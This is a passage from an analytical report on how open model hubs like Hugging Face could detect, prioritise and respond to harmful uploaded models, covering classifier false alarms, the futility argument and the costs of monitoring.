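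| Reports | Objections from visitors | Either, depending on the reporter's evidence | Obscure artifacts attract none, and a hostile group can report a harmless one | GPT-4chan drew complaints after its maker advertised it |
| Description | The purpose the uploader states | Potential | Uploaders leave it blank or disguise it | Wang and colleagues found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one hub restricts |
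| Family tree | The models and data behind an artifact | Potential | Uploaders omit or misstate the origin | Lin and colleagues used it to flag 11,598 language models as lacking safeguards |
| Observed use | What people ask for or make | Record | Private use leaves no trace, and decoys may attract unusual visitors | Bouchaud and Semenzin found that 73 percent of requests to their decoy Spaces were sexual |
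| Capability tests | What a model can do under test conditions | Potential | Memorised answers raise scores, and weak test methods lower them | AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind closed models on short cyber tasks |

Several of these signals fail together when an uploader leaves the model card blank. The description and the family tree both depend on what the uploader writes, and visitors rarely report a page with no information. Capability tests and observed use don't need the uploader's cooperation, but they take far more effort per artifact.

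Outsiders don't know how much Hugging Face uses signals other than reports. In July 2025, a week after 404 Media found deepfake models on the site, a reporter asked whether the company was looking for such content itself. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report any they knew of. She did not answer the question about proactive searches.

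### Three invented artifacts

Suppose a hub has to decide which of three artifacts to examine first. The artifacts and their figures are invented. The capability score runs from 0 to 100 and represents how much the artifact could help someone do serious harm.

| Artifact | Downloads | Reports | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular general-purpose model | 4,000,000 | 0 | 60 |
| Little-used model advertised for fraud | 300 | 3 | 20 |
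| Capable biological tool | 900 | 0 | 90 |

The general-purpose model ranks first by downloads, the fraud model by reports, and the biological tool by capability. Each ranking is reasonable because the general-purpose model could affect the most people, the fraud model is the only one that openly breaks a rule, and the biological tool could contribute to the worst event.

The hub could combine the three signals into one score:

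*S* = *w*₁ · *D* + *w*₂ · *R* + *w*₃ · *C*

Here *D* and *R* are the artifact's downloads and reports, each as a percentage of the highest figure in the group, and *C* is its capability score. The result depends on the three weights, which add up to one.

| Weights for downloads, reports and capability | General-purpose model | Fraud model | Biological tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 53 | 40 | 30 |
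| 20%, 50%, 30% | 38 | 56 | 27 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 52 | 34 | 63 |

The weights express a value judgement about how much a few probable frauds this month matter compared with a very small chance of an epidemic, so no amount of data would show which row is correct. Equal weights are a value judgement too, although they look neutral.

How the hub scales each signal matters almost as much. On the scale above, 300 downloads count for almost nothing next to four million. If the hub used logarithms, so that each tenfold increase counted the same, the fraud model's download score would rise from about 0 to 38. With equal weights, the fraud model would then score 52.5 and the general-purpose model 53.3, so another small change could reverse their order.

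Multiplying the signals instead of adding them would be worse, because two of the three artifacts have no reports and would score zero however dangerous they were.

The hub could instead keep three separate queues. A moderator can compare the fraud model's page with the rules in a few minutes, while the biological tool needs an outside expert and the general-purpose model needs a test. The hub would still have to divide staff time among the queues, but that division would be easier to debate than one hidden in a score. Within each queue, the hub could review the most downloaded artifacts first.

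### Most alarms can be false

A hub needs a way to pick out the artifacts worth ranking before it can rank them. If harmful artifacts are rare, most of what even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless.

Suppose a classifier checks all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, a total taken from Bouchaud and Semenzin, and 1 percent of them are harmful. Suppose also that it catches 93.7 percent of the harmful models, the recall that Wang and colleagues measured for their classifier of harmful image models, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The 1 percent and 2 percent are assumptions, and nobody has measured either across the hub.

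| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 27,173 | 1,827 | 29,000 |
| Harmless | 57,420 | 2,813,580 | 2,871,000 |
| Total | 84,593 | 2,815,407 | 2,900,000 |

Only 32 percent of the flags are correct. The classifier rarely flags a harmless model, but there are 99 harmless models for each harmful one.

Wang and colleagues reported a much higher figure, with 88 percent of their classifier's flags correct. But they measured this on a pool of image models that was mostly harmful by the classifier's own count, since it flagged 23,947 of the 28,948 models, or about 83 percent. When most of a pool is harmful, most flags are right almost regardless of how often the classifier misjudges harmless models.

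Their paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its figures allow a rough estimate if they apply to whole models. About 2,800 of the flags were wrong. At 93.7 percent recall, the pool would have contained about 22,500 harmful models and 6,400 harmless ones. The classifier would then have wrongly flagged about 44 percent of the harmless models, far more than the assumed 2 percent.

This rough estimate applies to hard cases, since every model in the pool had come up in a search for harmful content. Most of the models on Hugging Face, such as translators and speech recognisers, would be much easier to dismiss.

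The same problem affects the classifier that Lin and colleagues built for uncensored language models. Half of the models they tested it on were uncensored. If its errors were split evenly between the two halves, it wrongly flagged about 1.15 percent of the ordinary models. On a hub where 1 percent of models were harmful, only about 46 percent of its flags would be right.

### Narrowing the search first

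Researchers usually search by keyword before classifying, which raises the share of harmful artifacts among the candidates. 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates this way. Its classifier accepted 12,360 of them (70 percent), but nobody checked those decisions by hand.

Suppose a keyword search on the imaginary hub returned 58,000 models, including 60 percent of the harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 16,300 harmful models and, at the assumed rate, wrongly flag only about 800. About 95 percent of its flags would be right, but it would miss about 12,700 harmful models instead of 1,827, because the search would not have returned most of them.

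The gain in accuracy might also disappear, because harmless models that match suspicious keywords are the hardest to judge and the 2 percent rate probably wouldn't hold for them. At the 44 percent rate, the classifier would produce about 17,900 false alarms, and fewer than half of its flags would be right.

A second signal can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the family tree links half of all harmful models to a known harmful parent, and wrongly links 2 percent of harmless ones. If the hub acts only when both signals agree, it keeps about 13,600 of the correct flags and 1,150 of the false ones, so 92 percent are right. But if both signals make errors on the same text, and half of the first classifier's false alarms recur, only 32 percent of the remaining flags are right. That is the same share as with the classifier alone, and the hub has lost half of the harmful models it had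 caught.

### How much work would this be?

If a moderator spent ten minutes on each of the 84,593 flags, the review would take about 14,100 hours, or roughly eight years for one person. That is manageable for a company that hosts millions of models. The same classifier would flag about 73 of the roughly 2,500 new models each day, which would take 12 hours to review. A small team could keep up with new uploads even if it took years to clear the existing flags.

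Moderators can tolerate two false alarms for every correct one if a person checks each flagged model before the hub acts. A hub that deleted everything the classifier flagged would remove more than 57,000 harmless models. Staff could also choose their response according to the harm a mistake would do. Hiding a model suspected of depicting a private individual while someone checks it does little damage if the suspicion is wrong, but deleting a laboratory's model could interrupt other people's research.

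Finding rare catastrophic tools requires a different approach. If a hub held eight of them, a classifier with the same error rates would find seven or eight but also raise about 58,000 false alarms. Experts who already know the field, like those behind RAND's index, could find them with far less effort.

### Is monitoring futile once people have copies?

Even a perfect classifier could not recall a downloaded model. This can lead to a broader argument that monitoring is pointless:

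1. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the copy works without the hub.
2. Neither the hub nor the developer can recall or disable that copy.
3. Some people upload their copies elsewhere, so the artifact remains available after a hub removes it.
4. Anyone who wants the artifact can therefore still get it.
5. Monitoring is useful only if it stops people from getting or using harmful artifacts.
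6. Monitoring is therefore futile once people have copies.

Kamachee and colleagues answer the related argument, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", that one company's precautions achieve little if another company's unsafe models are already available. Their answer concerns fake intimate images and videos, but much of it applies to monitoring in general.

Downloaded copies of a model's weights work without the hub, and nobody can recall them. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, for example, the block did not affect existing copies. But hosted services can be shut off. A hub can disable a Space, and a company that runs a flagged image model for its customers can stop offering it.

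There is good evidence that removed artifacts remain available, but it overstates how often this happens. Wang and colleagues found 997 models on an archive site that had disappeared from Civitai. Because they started from the archive, they could find only models that had survived. Cui and colleagues' figure of 63 percent has the same weakness, since it covers models that people were still sharing through an archive. To measure how often removal works, someone would have to list the models before a ban and look for each one afterwards.

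The claim that anyone who wants the artifact can still get it is the weakest step in the argument. A determined person often can, but many people who misuse these tools are not determined. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many of those who make fake intimate images are teenagers with little technical skill. A boy who can make a fake nude of a classmate in two minutes in his browser may not bother if he has to find an archive, install software and learn to use it.

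In support, they cite research on online piracy, including a study in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although the pirated copies were still online. This shows that inconvenience changes behaviour, but the effect may not be the same size for people who want to make fake nudes. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Some would give up, while others would search harder.

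Download counts seem to weaken this reply. The models that Wang and colleagues flagged on the archive site averaged 23,023 downloads each, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. If the archive is really that popular, moving a model there may not deter many people. But the paper doesn't explain how the archive counts downloads, and one model with 19 million downloads accounts for about a tenth of the archive's total. The archive also indexes files stored on other sites, so its figures may include downloads from those sites.

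Discouraging casual users does much less to prevent rare disasters. If a biological tool could help one capable group start an epidemic, deterring a thousand curious people matters little. The futility argument is therefore largely right about monitoring such tools after release. The better response is to test before publication, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, and to withhold the weights or the most dangerous data if the results are bad.

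### What monitoring is for, apart from removal

The futility argument also overlooks that monitoring can help defenders even when it can't stop people from getting an artifact. A hospital that learns a downloadable model can find a certain kind of software flaw can look for that flaw in its own systems before attackers do. AISI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones also helps defenders prepare, even though AISI can't recall copies of the models.

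Monitoring also gives governments evidence for policy. Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, for example, drew on the AI Forensics study, as the Joint Economic Committee copy shows. An Arkansas law described by Kamachee and colleagues lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. To use it, the attorney general would need to know which generators people were using, and forum studies such as Cui and colleagues' provide some of that information.

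Developers can learn from monitoring records before their next release. For example, far fewer adult models on Civitai derive from the version of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data than from the first version. This comparison was possible only because monitors kept counting derived models after the first version's weights were public.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects, because the first widely available tools shape what later developers build and what users expect. They give the example of LAION-5B, which developers used for more than two years before LAION released a cleaned version. Models trained on the original are still common. This is a reason to examine a new kind of artifact in its first weeks, before others have built on it.

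### What hubs could do together

Each hub moderates separately, but users move freely between hubs. Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share hashes of the models they remove, track copies, and tell one another about removals.

Sharing hashes would require the fewest resources of these measures and would work well against bulk copying. Wang and colleagues found two Hugging Face repositories that, judging by the file names, held the same 9,982 files. At least 365 of the files were models the researchers had flagged.

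Hashes would work badly against uncensored language models, because compressing a model changes its files. A hash of the original would match none of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. Hubs would have to find each copy and add its hash separately.

A shared list would also spread mistakes. If one hub listed a harmless model, every hub that used the list automatically could remove it within minutes. Each entry should therefore name the hub that removed the model and give the reason, so that other hubs can act only on the categories they prohibit. Uploaders should also have one place to appeal.

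Tracking derivatives would catch some of what hashes miss. Several hubs record where copies came from, but in varying detail. TensorArt links to the original page, SeaArt only labels the source, and LiblibAI indicates only that a model is a copy. On SeaArt, 749 of the 806 flagged models came from Civitai. If all three hubs recorded the original's address, Civitai could notify them when it removed a model, and each could review its own copy the same day.

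When a hub removes a model, it could immediately suspend any compressed copies, because Lin and colleagues found that these behave much like their parents. It could send other derivatives to a moderator. Automatically deleting every derivative would go too far, because a merged model may have inherited little from the removed model, and someone may have retrained another derivative to remove the harmful ability.

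A few accounts make most of the compressed copies, and 10a Labs calls them the narrowest point in the supply of uncensored language models. A hub could ask these accounts to check a shared list before converting a model. This would not interfere with their ordinary work, but it would be effective only as long as the account holders cooperated and nobody replaced them.

Gating suits artifacts with a small, identifiable audience, such as sensitive biological data, because a university can vouch for an applicant. It suits image models less well, since nobody can confirm that a stranger will use one responsibly. The hub should remove an adapter made to depict a private individual, because gating it would add little.

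Safeguards on hosted models would cover people who find downloading too difficult. Model developers can't be relied on to provide them. Of the 1,141 full image models that Wang and colleagues flagged, only 45 included the most common safety checker, and the pages for eight of those told users how to turn it off. A filter run by the hosting company is much harder for users to disable. Wang and colleagues also want companies to screen models before offering them to customers.

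Safeguards on hosted use would probably prevent more casual abuse than the other three measures. They don't require hubs to agree with each other, and they work even when the uploader has written nothing. They don't affect people who run models on their own computers, so hubs would still need hashes and records of copies to make those models' files harder to find.

### The costs

Filtering hosted use requires software to scan the text and images people submit. A company can do this without saving the material, though it may be tempted to keep it for later analysis. Even the limited data that Bouchaud and Semenzin kept included photographs of people who probably didn't know that a stranger had uploaded them. Gating creates a list of named people who asked for a sensitive model, which could embarrass a novelist or endanger a dissident if it leaked.

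False alarms burden people who have done nothing wrong. At the assumed rate of 2 percent, and if the errors were independent, a laboratory that had published 50 harmless models would have a 64 percent chance of at least one being flagged. Large companies have staff to answer a hub's questions, but a graduate student may just delete the model. Kamachee and colleagues warn that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for academics and small developers.

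Filters can also obstruct people trying to stop an attack, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its own servers. The company complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards on commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Using GLM-5.2, its staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Providers could reduce this problem by verifying security teams in advance, but an unverified team would still be blocked during an emergency.

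Restrictions on sexual content also affect consenting adults. According to Kamachee and colleagues, a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and non-consensual images, and courts in some places may treat the consensual use as protected speech. A hub can justify removing a model that depicts one private individual much more easily than removing a general model that can draw nudity.

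A published list of harmful artifacts can help offenders find them. AI Forensics acknowledged that its report could lead people to Spaces with no safeguards, but decided that silence would do more harm because people were already using the tools. It notified Hugging Face before publication. Its reasoning is sound for the overall findings but less convincing for the page of sexual requests that the report reprinted from its decoys, because a summary would have made the same point without giving anyone wording to copy.

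Lin and colleagues said they would publish their list of uncensored models once their paper was accepted. They also planned to release a test set of harmful requests and uncensored models' answers to them. The list would let other researchers check the work, and 404 Media found banned models on Hugging Face by starting from a list that Wagner and Cetinic had compiled. But Lin and colleagues' list would also give anyone looking for an uncensored model more than 11,000 to choose from, and the answers in the test set could be used to train another one.

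The risk added by publishing a list of artifacts depends on how easily people can already find them. Uncensored models are often labeled as such in their names, so a list adds little to what a determined user could find by searching. Biological tools are harder for an outsider to identify and compare, so RAND had a better reason to withhold names from its index.
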